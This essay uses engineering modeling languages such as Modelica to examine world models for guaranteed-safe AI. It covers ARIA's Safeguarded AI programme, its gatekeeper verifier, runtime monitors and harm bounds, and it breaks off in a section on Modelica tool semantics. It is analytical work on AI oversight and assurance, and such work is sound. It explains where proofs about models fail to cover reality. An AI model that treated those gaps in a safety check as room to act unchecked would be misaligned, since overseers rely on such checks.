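# What engineering modeling languages teach about world models for guaranteed-safe AI

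## Models built from parts, and what a proof about a model shows

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for making AI systems safe by mathematical proof, whereas current practice relies mostly on testing. An AI system would act only when a proof shows that its actions are acceptable. Nobody can prove anything directly about streets, hospitals or people, so the proof is about a mathematical model of them, and the scheme is only as good as that model. Engineers have faced a similar problem for decades. They describe cars, aircraft and power grids in modeling languages, which let them build a model of a large system from ready-made models of its parts. Through this work they have learned when such models can be trusted.

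### World model, safety specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the approach and defined its three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its environment. The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, written in terms of the world model. The verifier is the program that proves that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. The Safeguarded AI programme of ARIA, a British public research funder, is one attempt to build all three parts.

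In the best case, the verifier also produces a certificate, which is evidence that a small, trusted program can check without repeating the search that found it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare that search to looking for a needle in a haystack, which is far harder than confirming that an object is a needle. The checking program can be a few hundred lines of human-written code, so people need to understand that code but don't need to read the proof. The AI system can also remain a black box, because it doesn't matter how the system arrived at its proposed output if that output passes the check.

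The scheme includes a world model because harm depends on outcomes. Without a model, a verifier can only check relations between an AI system's inputs and outputs, for instance that a program never returns a negative number. To show that no one gets hurt, it needs some account of what happens in the world after the output. The model need not be complete, and how much detail it needs depends on the specification. But it is still very hard to build, because the definition requires it to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification and to overapproximate them conservatively where feasible.

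People who certify conventional safety-critical systems arrive at much the same structure. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a guard that checks the driving decisions of a self-driving car. Engineers can build the guard by traditional methods and have high confidence in it. But the guard checks each proposed action by simulating it against a model of the road and traffic, so it does not catch errors in that model.

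### How an engineer builds a model from components

Bloomfield and Rushby note that the model of the world for a simple control system is a set of differential equations. Engineers rarely write out these equations by hand for a whole machine. They build the model from component models, which are reusable submodels of single parts, each with its own equations, parameters and connection points. They do this in a language such as Modelica, a non-proprietary language for modeling physical systems. Its design began in 1996.

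*Mixed Domain Modeling in Modelica* (Clauss, Elmqvist and colleagues, 2002) gives a small motor drive as an example of a model built from parts. The top level of the model contains only declarations of a controller, a motor, a gearbox with a ratio of 100 and a load with an inertia of 10, followed by four connections between them. The motor is itself built from smaller parts, and equations appear only in the parts at the lowest level.

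Parts affect one another through quantities at their connection points, called connectors. An electrical pin has a voltage and a current, and the end of a rotating shaft has an angle and a torque. When the engineer connects two pins, the language adds one equation that sets the voltages equal and another that makes the currents sum to zero, which is Kirchhoff's current law. Mechanical and fluid connections follow the same pattern, in which one quantity is equal on both sides and the other, such as force, torque or fluid flow, sums to zero.

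The equations inside a component have no fixed input and output. A resistor obeys R·i = v, where R is resistance, i current and v voltage. Modelica treats this as a statement that the two sides are equal, whereas an ordinary programming language would compute one side and store the result in the other. The simulation tool (the software that turns model text into equations and solves them numerically) determines from the rest of the circuit whether to solve for the current or the voltage. The person who writes the resistor model doesn't need to know which, so the same model can be used in any circuit.

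The Modelica Association's *Modelica Language Specification version 3.7-dev* calls the next step flattening. The tool replaces the hierarchy of parts with one large system of equations, combining those of every component with those from the connections. These are usually differential-algebraic equations, which mix rates of change with constraints that hold at every instant.

The constraints make composition more complicated than it looks. Clauss and colleagues give the example of two rotating bodies with a rigid connection between them. Separately, each body has an angle and a speed that can start at any value, which makes four free quantities. Connecting the bodies forces their angles and speeds to match, so only two free quantities remain. The connection also adds an unknown, the torque that one body passes to the other, which no equation gives directly. The tool has to differentiate the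 constraint "the angles are equal" twice to get an equation saying that the accelerations are equal, and can then solve for the torque. If the bodies have inertias J₁ and J₂ and a torque τ drives the first, the torque passed to the second is τ·J₂/(J₁ + J₂), a formula that results from the connection and appears in neither component model.

Finally, a numerical solver finds starting values that satisfy all the equations at once, then moves forward in time, computing each variable at each step. Clauss and colleagues wrote in 2002 that Modelica suited models with more than a hundred thousand equations.

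### A heated room

An example small enough to do by hand shows what a proof about such a model amounts to. Among the standard parts that Clauss and colleagues list are a heat capacitance and a thermal conductor. Let the capacitance C stand for the air and furniture of a room, and let the conductor G stand for its walls. Add a heater that supplies power P and an outside temperature Ta. The connectors carry temperature and heat flow, and the heat flows at the point where the parts meet must balance. Writing T for the room temperature, the connected parts give one equation:

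C dT/dt = P − G(T − Ta)

The room warms at a rate set by the heater's power minus the heat that leaks through the walls. Suppose the heater gives at most 200 W and the outside temperature is at most 20 °C. The safety specification is that the room stays below 50 °C.

The temperature stops changing when the leak equals the heating, at T = Ta + P/G. If the walls conduct exactly 10 watts per degree, the room settles at no more than 20 + 200/10 = 40 °C. If we know only that G is at least 8 watts per degree, the worst case is 20 + 200/8 = 45 °C.

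In the second case, a room at 45 °C or more is at least 25 degrees warmer than outside, so it loses at least 8 × 25 = 200 W through the walls. The heater cannot supply more than that, so the temperature cannot rise. A room that starts at or below 45 °C therefore never gets above it, which proves the specification holds.

The argument doesn't require solving the differential equation or knowing the value of C. It also holds however the heater switches and the weather changes, as long as both stay within their limits. The certificate consists of only the number 45 and the inequality 200 ≤ 8 × 25. In a model with a hundred thousand equations, finding the analogous number would be hard, but checking it would still be comparatively easy.

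### Sound and precise are different virtues

The bounds of 40 °C and 45 °C come from two models of the same walls. The model with G = 10 is more precise, but if the real walls conduct 9 watts per degree, the room can reach 42.2 °C and the 40 °C bound is false. The model with "G is at least 8" covers that wall and every wall that leaks more, so its looser bound of 45 °C still holds. This second model is a sound overapproximation, which means its set of possible behaviors includes everything the real system can do, and usually more.

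If the model specifies only that G is at least 5 watts per degree, the temperature bound rises to 60 °C. The model is still sound, but it can no longer be used to prove that the room stays within the 50 °C limit. That proof needs a lower bound on G of about 6.7 watts per degree. With a lower bound below that, the proof fails even though the room may be safe.

Leaving G open within a range, with no probabilities attached, is an example of nondeterminism. In *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015), Edward A. Lee, a computer engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguishes nondeterminism, which is about what is possible, from probability, which is about what is likely. Dalrymple and colleagues want to treat human behavior as nondeterministic, since a model of it that is both accurate and readable may be out of reach. The world model would contain a set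 of things each person might do, and the proof would have to hold for all of them. Assuming that "a person may do anything physically possible" is easy to write and certainly sound, but it is too broad to be useful, like allowing the wall in the heated-room example to have a conductance of 5.

Lee and Marjan Sirjani explain soundness in *What Good are Models?* (2018). Suppose a detailed model of a product has three components that cost 10, 20 and 30, and a cruder model contains only the statement that the total is under 100. The crude model is sound because whatever follows from it about the total is also true in the detailed model. It is incomplete because it can't be used to prove even that the total, which is 60, is under 70. Soundness relates one model to another, so it can be proved mathematically. Lee and Sirjani call the relation between a model and the physical thing faithfulness,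 and they point out that measurement can establish it only approximately. The claim that the walls conduct at least 8 watts per degree is about faithfulness, so someone has to measure the walls to check it.

Adding detail also does not reliably make a model more faithful. In *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lee gives the example of a collision between rigid objects, which involves deformation, damping and sound waves in the material. Physicists can model all of these, but the parameters are so uncertain that a much simpler model may predict the result as well or better.

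### Simulating and validating

Simulating the heated room with G = 10, full heating and 20 °C outside produces a single curve that climbs from 20 °C toward 40 °C. Lee and Sirjani write that simulation reveals one possible behavior for one set of inputs, whereas model checking, an exhaustive kind of proof, covers every possible behavior for a family of inputs. A thousand simulations with G between 9 and 11 would all stay under 42.3 °C, but they wouldn't show how hot the room gets if the wall's G is 8. Lee and Sirjani also advise against simulating nondeterministic models at all. The simulator has to pick one of the possible behaviors, and unless it picks the way the real system does, the result doesn't indicate what is likely.

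A simulation also follows its equations only approximately. The simplest solver assumes that the current rate of change holds for a fixed time step and calculates the next value from it. Suppose the time step for the room with G = 10 is 1.5 times C/G, the room's natural response time. The simulated temperature goes from 20 °C to 50 °C, then down to 35 °C, then up to 42.5 °C, while the exact solution never passes 40 °C. Good solvers shorten their steps to avoid errors this large, but they never quite eliminate the error, which is why Lee suggests treating the simulation as a different model from the differential equation.

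Validation means comparing a model with measurements of the real system. For the room, we could run the heater at 200 W on a day when it is 20 °C outside and wait for the temperature to settle. If it settles at 41 °C, the walls conduct about 9.5 watts per degree, which is consistent with the assumption of at least 8. Lee and Sirjani describe this as the ordinary method of science, in which we devise an experiment that could show the model to be wrong, and if the experiment fails to do so, that is the best support available. *From Physical Devices to RTL Models* (2026), a work on abstraction in chip design, makes the same distinction and says that engineers validate models against observation, or against more precise models, and do not prove them in any absolute sense.

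Such evidence covers only the conditions tested. A model's validity domain is the range of conditions and questions for which there is evidence that its answers are accurate enough. If the owner later insulates the walls and lowers G to 6, the room can reach 53.3 °C. The insulation is a sensible improvement, but it takes the room outside the model's validity domain.

Suppose a computer in the corner gives off 100 W. This is an unmodeled phenomenon, a real effect that the equation has no term for. The room now receives up to 300 W, and with walls at 8 watts per degree the limit rises to 20 + 300/8 = 57.5 °C. With any walls below 10 watts per degree, the room will pass 50 °C if the heater stays on full.

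The proof is still correct, and a checker that accepted the certificate yesterday will accept it today, because the proof concerns an equation with one source of heat. But the room is unsafe. A stronger theorem prover or a better solver would not help. *From Physical Devices to RTL Models* notes that a high-quality simulator "cannot recover a physical effect omitted from the model". A measurement taken while the computer was running would find the problem. A runtime monitor, which checks during operation that measurements still agree with the model on which a proof rests, might also find it.

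### Lee's distinction: which one has to conform, the model or the thing?

Proofs about models still have value, and chips and software depend on them with great success. Lee explains that success by distinguishing two uses of models.

Scientists judge a model by how well it matches the existing thing it describes, whereas engineers judge the thing they build by how well it matches the model that specifies it. Lee (2016) writes in *Resurrecting Laplace's Demon*, "To a scientist, the model is flawed. To an engineer, the realization is flawed." Astronomers revise a predicted orbit when the planet departs from it, but a manufacturer throws away a chip that departs from its logic diagram.

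Manufacturers have become very good at making chips that match their logic diagrams. Lee observes that modern circuits perform the same logical function billions of times per second, for years, without a mistake. A proof about the logic diagram is therefore nearly as good as a proof about the chip. Under some conditions, such as immersion in salt water, a computer will do things that no program specifies, but the owner can mostly control those conditions.

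The same equation can serve in either role. Suppose the heated-room equation is part of a contract for a test chamber. The builder must deliver walls that conduct at least 8 watts per degree, and the operator must keep other heat sources out. If somebody finds a computer in the chamber, the chamber violates the contract, and the computer has to be removed. For an existing living room whose occupants do as they please, the equation is a scientific model, and finding a computer there shows that the model was wrong.

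Confusing the two kinds of model leads to mistakes. An engineer who simulates a robot arm specified as frictionless will see it perform as designed, because the simulation contains only what the designers put in. Lee and Sirjani quote a saying among practitioners that simulation is "doomed to succeed". Such a simulation can help check whether the specification describes a robot that anyone would want, but it is not evidence of how a metal arm will behave. In the abstract of a keynote, *A Fundamental Look at Models and Intelligence*, Lee blames many misuses of models on confusion about which kind is in use.

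This distinction is a problem for guaranteed-safe AI. The verifier, its checker and the hardware they run on can all conform to engineering models, but most of what a general world model has to describe was not built to a specification. Traffic, patients and the economy can't be rejected as defective when they depart from the model. That part of the world model is scientific and needs validation, and the track record of formal proof for chips and software doesn't carry over to it. Lee (2024), in *Certainty or Intelligence*, a talk about AI, accordingly says that formal methods can provide confidence only "in a model, not in a system".

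Lee also makes a bolder claim in that talk, that certainty and intelligence exclude each other. The argument uses Bayes' law, the rule for revising a probability after an observation. For a statement S and an observation O it reads

p(S | O) = p(O | S) p(S) / p(O)

If p(S) = 1, then p(O | S) = p(O) and the revised probability is still 1, so a system that is certain of its model cannot learn that the model is wrong. For example, someone who is certain that the heater is the only source of heat, and then reads 55 °C on the thermometer, has to conclude that the thermometer is broken.

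This is right, but it counts against careless use of proofs more than against proofs themselves. The heated-room proof shows only that if the equation and its limits hold, the room stays below 50 °C. We can still give those assumptions a probability below 1. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a world model should include uncertainty about itself, and offer a simple calculation. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a million per step, the guarantee falls to about 37% after a million steps. Someone also has to estimate ε, and the person who forgot the computer would have left it out of that estimate too.

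One way to ease the difficulty is to rely more on engineering models, which things are built to match, and less on scientific models, which must match things as they are. Lee suggests limiting what an AI can do, as flight-envelope protection limits what a pilot can do. Dalrymple and colleagues list devices that could be built to a provable specification, such as DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens. Bloomfield and Rushby point to automatic emergency braking, which needs only a simple sensor and a model of vehicle dynamics. Strong assurance is feasible for it within a narrow domain, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. These are good ideas, but they gain certainty by narrowing their scope. Automatic braking does nothing about other hazards, and a hard stop can itself cause a rear-end collision.

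Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the worry that no model of the open part of the world could be accurate enough. They argue that an AI system that could seriously endanger humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This does not seem to follow, because a planner needs accuracy only about what its own plan involves, and it can choose a plan that relies on parts of the world it understands. A safety proof has to cover every relevant effect of everything the system might do, which might be impossible even when a model is accurate enough for planning.

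Their better reply is that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world that may be false, and a world model at least states them explicitly. The heated-room equation was wrong, but anyone who reads it can see that it includes only one source of heat and can check the room for another.

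## The ARIA Safeguarded AI programme: what its world models must do

The heated-room equation has a single source of heat, and anyone can check it in a minute. The British funder ARIA set up its Safeguarded AI programme to model things as large as a national power grid and to prove AI systems safe relative to those models. The programme has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. David Dalrymple, a software engineer, designed it and was a lead author of the paper that defined guaranteed-safe AI. ARIA has changed the plan a good deal since 2024, but the original still shows most clearly what a world model would have to do.

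### All relevant effects

Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to cover every effect relevant to the specification, which is unusual in engineering. Engineers usually build a model to answer a narrower question chosen in advance. A model that predicts a motor's speed can leave out the motor's noise, and someone else will look into the noise if it matters. With a safety proof, no one else will look into what the model leaves out. If the specification is that no one gets hurt, the model has to include every way of getting hurt, or something that covers it.

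Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on six levels, by how much safety each would give if it were built. The right-hand column of the table below applies the levels to the heated room.

| Level | World model | Example for the heated room |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the AI system's design | A controller trained on past temperatures |
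| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts the next temperature |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models made by humans | A program that proposes many heat equations, with a probability for each |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | The heat equation with a distribution for G, after an expert has checked every term |
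| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | The same equation with a proof that it covers everything the physics of air and brick allows |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world | "The controller never requests more than 200 W" |

At Level 4, a coarse model is a "sound abstraction" if it allows every change that the detailed physics can produce in a moment, with the states before and after described in the model's coarse terms. For example, if the molecules of air and brick can move in a way that takes the room from "below 45 °C" to "above 45 °C", the coarse model has to include that change.

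Level 5 is more limited than it looks, because a property that holds in every possible world is usually a property of the outputs alone. A Level 5 proof can cover the power that the controller requests but not the temperature of the room, which depends on the walls.

Dalrymple and colleagues put models that engineers write by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, at Level 4 or 5. This seems high, because experts audit such models closely but don't normally derive them from fundamental physics with a formal proof. Most engineering models are probably closer to Level 3.

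One system can combine strict models of its sensors with weaker models of the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues resort to nondeterminism for human behavior, partly because a readable and highly accurate model of a person would itself be an artificial general intelligence.

Nondeterminism makes verification too conservative when a model includes many people. Suppose a million households each draw between 0 and 5 kilowatts, with an average of 1 kilowatt. If they act independently, the total is almost always very close to 1 gigawatt. But if the model contains only the range, the verifier has to allow for every household drawing 5 kilowatts at once, so it can approve a grid only if the grid can supply 5 gigawatts.

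### The gatekeeper and its harm bound

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, proposes a "gatekeeper" between a powerful AI system and the world. In outline, building one starts with AI models that read scientific papers and data, question experts, and propose changes to a mathematical model of the application. People review every change, much as programmers review each other's code. Other AI models do the same for the safety specification, in dialogue with stakeholders. Another AI model searches for a proof that an autonomous controller meets the specification, and a formally verified program checks the proof certificate. The controller goes into operation only if the check succeeds.

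Dalrymple contrasts the gatekeeper's certificate with current evaluations, which put a finite list of questions to an AI model and estimate how often the answers are unsafe. The certificate covers a set of starting conditions that may be infinite. For every one of them, the probability that events take an unsafe course is at most a stated p.

Dalrymple gives an example of a specification. In slightly simplified notation it reads

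E_ω [ ∃v: Harmed(v, AI acts, ω) ∧ ¬Harmed(v, AI does nothing, ω) ] < 10⁻⁴

Here v is a person and ω stands for everything the model leaves to chance, such as weather and equipment faults. To evaluate the formula, we run the model twice with the same ω, once with the AI controller in charge and once with the AI doing nothing. The pair counts against the controller if someone is harmed in the first run but not in the second. The probability of drawing such a pair must be below one in ten thousand.

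The formula gives no credit for harm the AI prevents. If a grid controller averts a blackout and a hundred injuries, the pair still counts against it if one other person is hurt who would have been fine without it.

It also requires more of the world model than a forecast would. While the controller is running, nobody can observe what would have happened on the same day if it had done nothing. Engineers could compare many days with the controller to many days without it, but that only gives averages. Suppose an injury happens on one day in a hundred, with or without the controller. The controller may cause none of the injuries that happen while it is running, because the same ones would have happened without it, or it may cause all of them, because without it the injuries would have fallen on different days. The averages are the same in both cases, so the bound depends on a part of the model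 that these comparisons can't determine.

### A language for every kind of model

An ontology here is a list of the kinds of things in the world and the ways they can relate. Dalrymple doesn't want people to write one for the programme, because the world is endlessly complex and any such list would be inadequate. Dalrymple instead wants a "meta-ontology", a framework in which people and AI systems can write whatever models an application needs. Ordinary differential equations are one such framework. They require that a state change at a rate that depends on the state, but they leave open what the state consists of, so they can model both rooms and planets.

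The new framework would have very few restrictions. The set of possible states must be σ-compact, which means that countably many compact (roughly, closed and bounded) pieces cover it. Ordinary three-dimensional space qualifies, since balls of radius 1, 2, 3 and so on cover it. The dynamics can be any rule that lets us deduce something about some quantities from information about others.

The framework also has to combine probability and nondeterminism in one model. In the heated room, we might have a probability for the weather but only a range for the walls. If it is warmer than 20 °C outside on one day in a hundred, and G is at least 8 watts per degree, the probability that the room would settle above 45 °C on a given day is at most one in a hundred for any G in that range. Mathematicians represent this mixture as a set of probability distributions, one for each possibility left open.

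ARIA assigned the mathematics to research teams. Its *Safeguarded AI* page on these theory teams lists 22 projects, seven of them closed. Many use category theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with how structures combine, and some of the work is about combining proofs as well as models. ARIA expects a single, dissertation-length definition of languages for modeling a wide range of domains and soundly overapproximating them.

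In an appendix, Dalrymple lists the existing modeling languages that the new one should unify. They include

- differential equations (ordinary, partial, stochastic, random and jump-diffusion)
- Markov processes, in which the next state depends only on the present one, and some related kinds of games
- hybrid systems, which mix continuous change with sudden switches
- Petri nets, which represent a process as tokens moving through a network
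- probabilistic models, from Bayesian networks to large language models

The list doesn't include differential-algebraic equations, Modelica, or SysML, a language engineers use to describe the structure and requirements of large systems. This is an odd gap in a plan to compose models of physical systems, since even two rigidly connected rotating bodies lead to differential-algebraic equations.

The omission doesn't rule out such models. Dalrymple calls the list an initial one, and a rule for deducing some quantities from others could be Ohm's law as easily as a law of planetary motion. The greater loss may be the experience of Modelica users, who have spent decades finding out what goes wrong when they connect component models. The programme's second thesis, from 2026, has the same omission in its examples of modeling languages.

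### Which parts of the world qualify

Dalrymple planned to start the programme with one narrow domain. Two of the seven criteria for choosing it concern the world model directly. The domain should be "known in principle", meaning that scientists broadly agree on how it works and can measure it in enough detail. It should also be "predictable in principle", meaning that small differences in the starting conditions don't ruin the prediction. The difficulty should come from the number of moving parts. Other criteria are practical. For instance, people should already have some way of handling the problem, so that the new controller can be compared with it.

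Balancing a power grid fits quite well. The physics of circuits is long established and operators measure their networks constantly, although grid models have failed to reproduce some real blackouts. But Dalrymple's list of candidates also includes weather prediction, the textbook case of sensitivity to starting conditions, and planning research and development, for which there is no settled science.

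Dalrymple also wanted models from different domains to connect. For example, a lockdown changes electricity demand, and vaccine research changes the course of an epidemic. A specialist in one domain could easily leave such effects out, but a model of all relevant effects has to include them.

### Early applications and the turn to cybersecurity

Nine teams started on applications in 2025 (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). One project, SAGEflex, worked on energy from February 2025 to May 2026. Millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries will join Britain's grid over the next decade, too many for a control room to direct one by one. Learning agents could coordinate them, but according to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* page, the lack of safety guarantees keeps the industry from adopting them.

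PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, a page by the laboratory behind the project, lists two key outputs from 2026. The first is a method for coordinating large populations of devices while accounting for uncertainty and network limits. The second is a demonstration that AI data centers could help steady the grid's frequency by using a learned controller to cap their processors' power in real time. Both could be useful to a grid operator, but neither certifies that a controller is safe relative to a world model. The project did aim to prepare its software for the gatekeeper workflow and to work out what grid applications would require of it.

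Another team, led by the start-up HASH, worked on the supply of medicines. ARIA reports that the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and is now working with companies on products. A guarantee would still have to be built on this groundwork.

The programme changed course while these projects were under way. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview from November 2025, Dalrymple explained that AI models had improved faster than expected. ARIA had earmarked £18 million for one organization to develop machine learning for the gatekeeper workflow. Dalrymple now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive by default and thought the selection would probably end without a winner, so ARIA cancelled it.

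Dalrymple has since become the programme's technical advisor. Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the start, took over as director. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, while letting existing projects finish. It said it had based the plan on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that this had turned out to be false.

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the programme's second thesis, moves the £18 million into tools for modeling and proof. Ammann considers a timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and makes the resilience of society the new aim. The plan starts with cybersecurity and extends to energy, transport and other physical systems as the tools mature. But the programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether there will be another call for applications.

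ARIA has since funded eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Under the terms on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, teams must state their threat models and assumptions, and a separate partner attacks what they build.

This makes the world model much easier to write. Programmers write software to match a specification, so a model of it is what Lee would call an engineering model. To prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, we need a model of the processor and perhaps of the attacker's access, but not of households or the weather. Ammann points to an earlier American programme, HACMS, whose verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

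It is a sensible place to start, but success there would be weak evidence that anyone can build an adequate model of a power grid. That harder claim is still untested, and the pivot isn't evidence against it, because ARIA changed course over the speed of AI progress and not because a grid model had failed. For sciences such as climate modeling and epidemiology, Ammann now suggests that verification may have to target consistency instead of correctness. That is a much weaker standard, since a consistent model of an epidemic can still be wrong.

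### How long a guarantee lasts

Suppose somebody does build a good model of a grid. The (1 − ε)ⁿ bound from Dalrymple and colleagues, where ε limits the chance of a model error at each of n steps, shows how good it would have to be. Take ε = 10⁻⁶ and a controller that acts once a second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^86,400 ≈ e^(−0.0864) ≈ 0.917

The guarantee falls from about 92% after a day to about 55% after a week, and is effectively zero (about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴) after a year, or 31.5 million steps.

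After only a day, the 8% allowance for model error is more than 800 times the 10⁻⁴ in Dalrymple's harm bound. Reducing the allowance to 10⁻⁴ would require an ε of about 10⁻⁹ for one day of operation and about 3 × 10⁻¹² for a year.

The formula requires that the chance of an error at each step, given no earlier error, is at most ε. Without that condition, the lower bound on the chance of no error is 1 − nε, which is 91% after a day and reaches zero after a million steps. The actual risk may be lower than either bound implies, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. Errors also come in clusters. For example, a forgotten heat source makes the model wrong for a whole afternoon. For the same average error rate, clustering leaves more days with no error.

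Dividing the year into short deployments helps only if somebody learns something between deployments that makes an error on the next day less likely. Otherwise, 365 days at 92% each multiply out to the same tiny number.

Dalrymple describes a design in which the world model has to be right only about the next few moments and about what a simple backup controller can do. Before each action, a verifier checks whether the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. But an unmodeled phenomenon could make the backup fail, and the verifier would not detect this because it relies on the same model.

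A value for ε could come from a record of operation. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without any intervention, from which we may conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. This inference is loose, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure. For 95% confidence, the car would have to cover about three million miles without one.

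By the same rule, showing that ε is at most 10⁻⁶ per second takes three million seconds of faultless prediction, or about 35 days, which is quite feasible. Showing that it is at most 10⁻⁹ takes 95 years, and 3 × 10⁻¹² takes about 30,000 years. Running many installations in parallel could shorten this, but only if their conditions are alike and stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues note, for example, that other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them.

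We could also calculate ε from a probability distribution over many candidate models, updated on data by Bayes' law. Exact calculation is usually intractable, though approximations are improving. More seriously, a phenomenon missing from every candidate gets no probability, however much data we collect. For the parts of a model that follow from well-tested physics, mathematicians may be able to prove a bound on an approximation's error, but we would not learn from the proof that the owner has insulated the walls. For the other parts, ε is an expert's opinion, and it is hard to see how an expert could justify a number like 10⁻⁹.

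### Can anybody build an adequate model?

Some critics think that world models good enough for a safety proof are out of reach. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory proved that the software of the Perseverance Mars lander would not fail through bugs of its own, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it. Dickson argues that if it were remotely practical to prove that a drone can't crash or that a self-driving car can't hit anyone, we would already have such proofs, because they would be worth a great deal of money.

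Dickson also claims that to predict whether a new virus is harmful, we would have to simulate a whole human body for years. In 2022 the leading simulation covered 20 minutes of a single minimal cell's life, and the body has some 36 trillion cells. This part of the argument is weaker, because it assumes that a safety proof needs exact prediction. Dalrymple and colleagues propose narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesizer that cannot make certain pathogens, which don't require simulating a body.

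In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a software-testing library with about a million users, argues that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. Parts of reality are also unknown. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that biologists can't account for roughly 40% of the RNA in humans, and would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

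Together, the two critiques make a strong case. An overapproximation protects us against uncertainty about the quantities in the model, as a range for G protects us against leaky or tight walls, but not against a quantity that nobody thought of. We can loosen the model to allow for surprises, but if we know little about them, a model loose enough to be sound will be too loose to prove anything useful. The more open the domain, the harder it is to build a model that is both sound and useful.

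Ammann answered these critiques before becoming director. The core of the reply is that a guarantee needs a sound model and not an exact one. The heated room shows how far this can go. Let us add a term Q for heat from any source we haven't thought of:

C dT/dt = P + Q − G(T − Ta)

If Q is at most 30 W, the room stays at or below 20 + 230/8 = 48.75 °C, and the proof still works. We only need a limit on the total heat from everything unforeseen, which is often much easier to find, for example from past electricity bills, than it is to foresee the computer in the corner. So unknown phenomena don't make proof impossible in principle. But the room can tolerate only just under 40 W of unexpected heat, and the computer gives off 100 W.

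Ammann's treatment of viruses has the same strength and weakness. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, we could compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it enter. This requires modeling only a tiny patch of cell membrane for each pair. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, as a sound overapproximation may, and Ammann concedes that it is beyond current capabilities. But Dickson had pointed out that a DNA sequence could also do harm if someone inserted it into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. A model of how viruses enter cells may be sound for infection, but it doesn't include this, and a guarantee that a sequence can't harm anyone still depends on a complete list of the ways it could.

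Ammann also limits the claim to domains that science understands well and that aren't chaotic, such as grids and supply chains. This excludes chatbots, as well as problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their actions average out. That condition is hard to meet for the million households. Averaging gives the comfortable figure of 1 gigawatt only if we use probabilities and assume that households act fairly independently, which nondeterminism was supposed to make unnecessary. Households don't act independently when a televised football match reaches half-time and many viewers put the kettle on at once.

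Ammann relies on runtime monitors and a fallback to more cautious operation to handle the remaining errors. Hatfield-Dodds remarks that these safeguards would be pointless if anyone really believed the guarantee.

In such limited domains the reply seems right, because the guarantee is meaningful if engineers can reliably bound the effect of everything they have left out and the proof allows for it. But the restriction defeats much of the scheme's original purpose, since the AI systems that most worry its proponents would act in open domains and on people. Ammann answers that many narrow applications can add up to a broad one, and that securing software and infrastructure would reduce the damage a hostile AI could do. That is plausible, but it supports protecting particular targets and provides no guarantee about what the AI system does elsewhere.

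## Modelica and SysML v2: how precisely a language fixes what a model means

The meaning of the heated-room equation is clear because we can read it and solve it by hand. Engineers can't do that with a model of a hundred thousand equations. They write Modelica text, and a tool translates it into equations, applies a method for solving them and fills in any starting values the text doesn't specify. If two tools do this differently, the same text stands for two different models, and a property proved for one may not hold for the other.

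### What the specification leaves to the tool

The Modelica specification is about 300 pages long, mostly in ordinary prose, and defines the language through rules for translating a model's text into flat equations. Kurzbach, Lenord and colleagues illustrate the translation with a train in *Design proposal of a standardized Base Modelica language*. The model's text declares a locomotive and two wagons, of 100 and 200 tonnes, and joins them with two "connect" statements. A Modelica tool copies in each component's equations and gives every variable a unique name, such as wagon.flange_a.f for the force at one end of the first wagon. This wagon is 50 meters long, so two of the equations place its ends 25 meters either side of its center. The tool then replaces each connect statement with the usual pair of equations, here for the positions and forces at the joined ends.

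After that, the tool has much more freedom. As the Modelica Association puts it, the specification "does not define how to simulate a model". It defines equations that the result should satisfy as well as possible, and the tool still has to

- differentiate constraints where necessary, as for two rigidly connected bodies
- choose the states, which are the variables that the solver carries forward in time and from which it computes the others
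- complete the starting conditions if the text gives too few
- choose which unknowns to guess first when it can solve some equations only by guessing and improving the guess
- solve everything numerically, including at moments when something changes suddenly

If the equations and starting conditions have exactly one solution, these choices should affect only the numerical error. But Modelica text often leaves the starting conditions incomplete. The heated room needs one starting condition, because its equation gives the rate of change only once we know the temperature. A large model needs one for each state, but connections reduce the number of states, so users can struggle to work out how many to supply.

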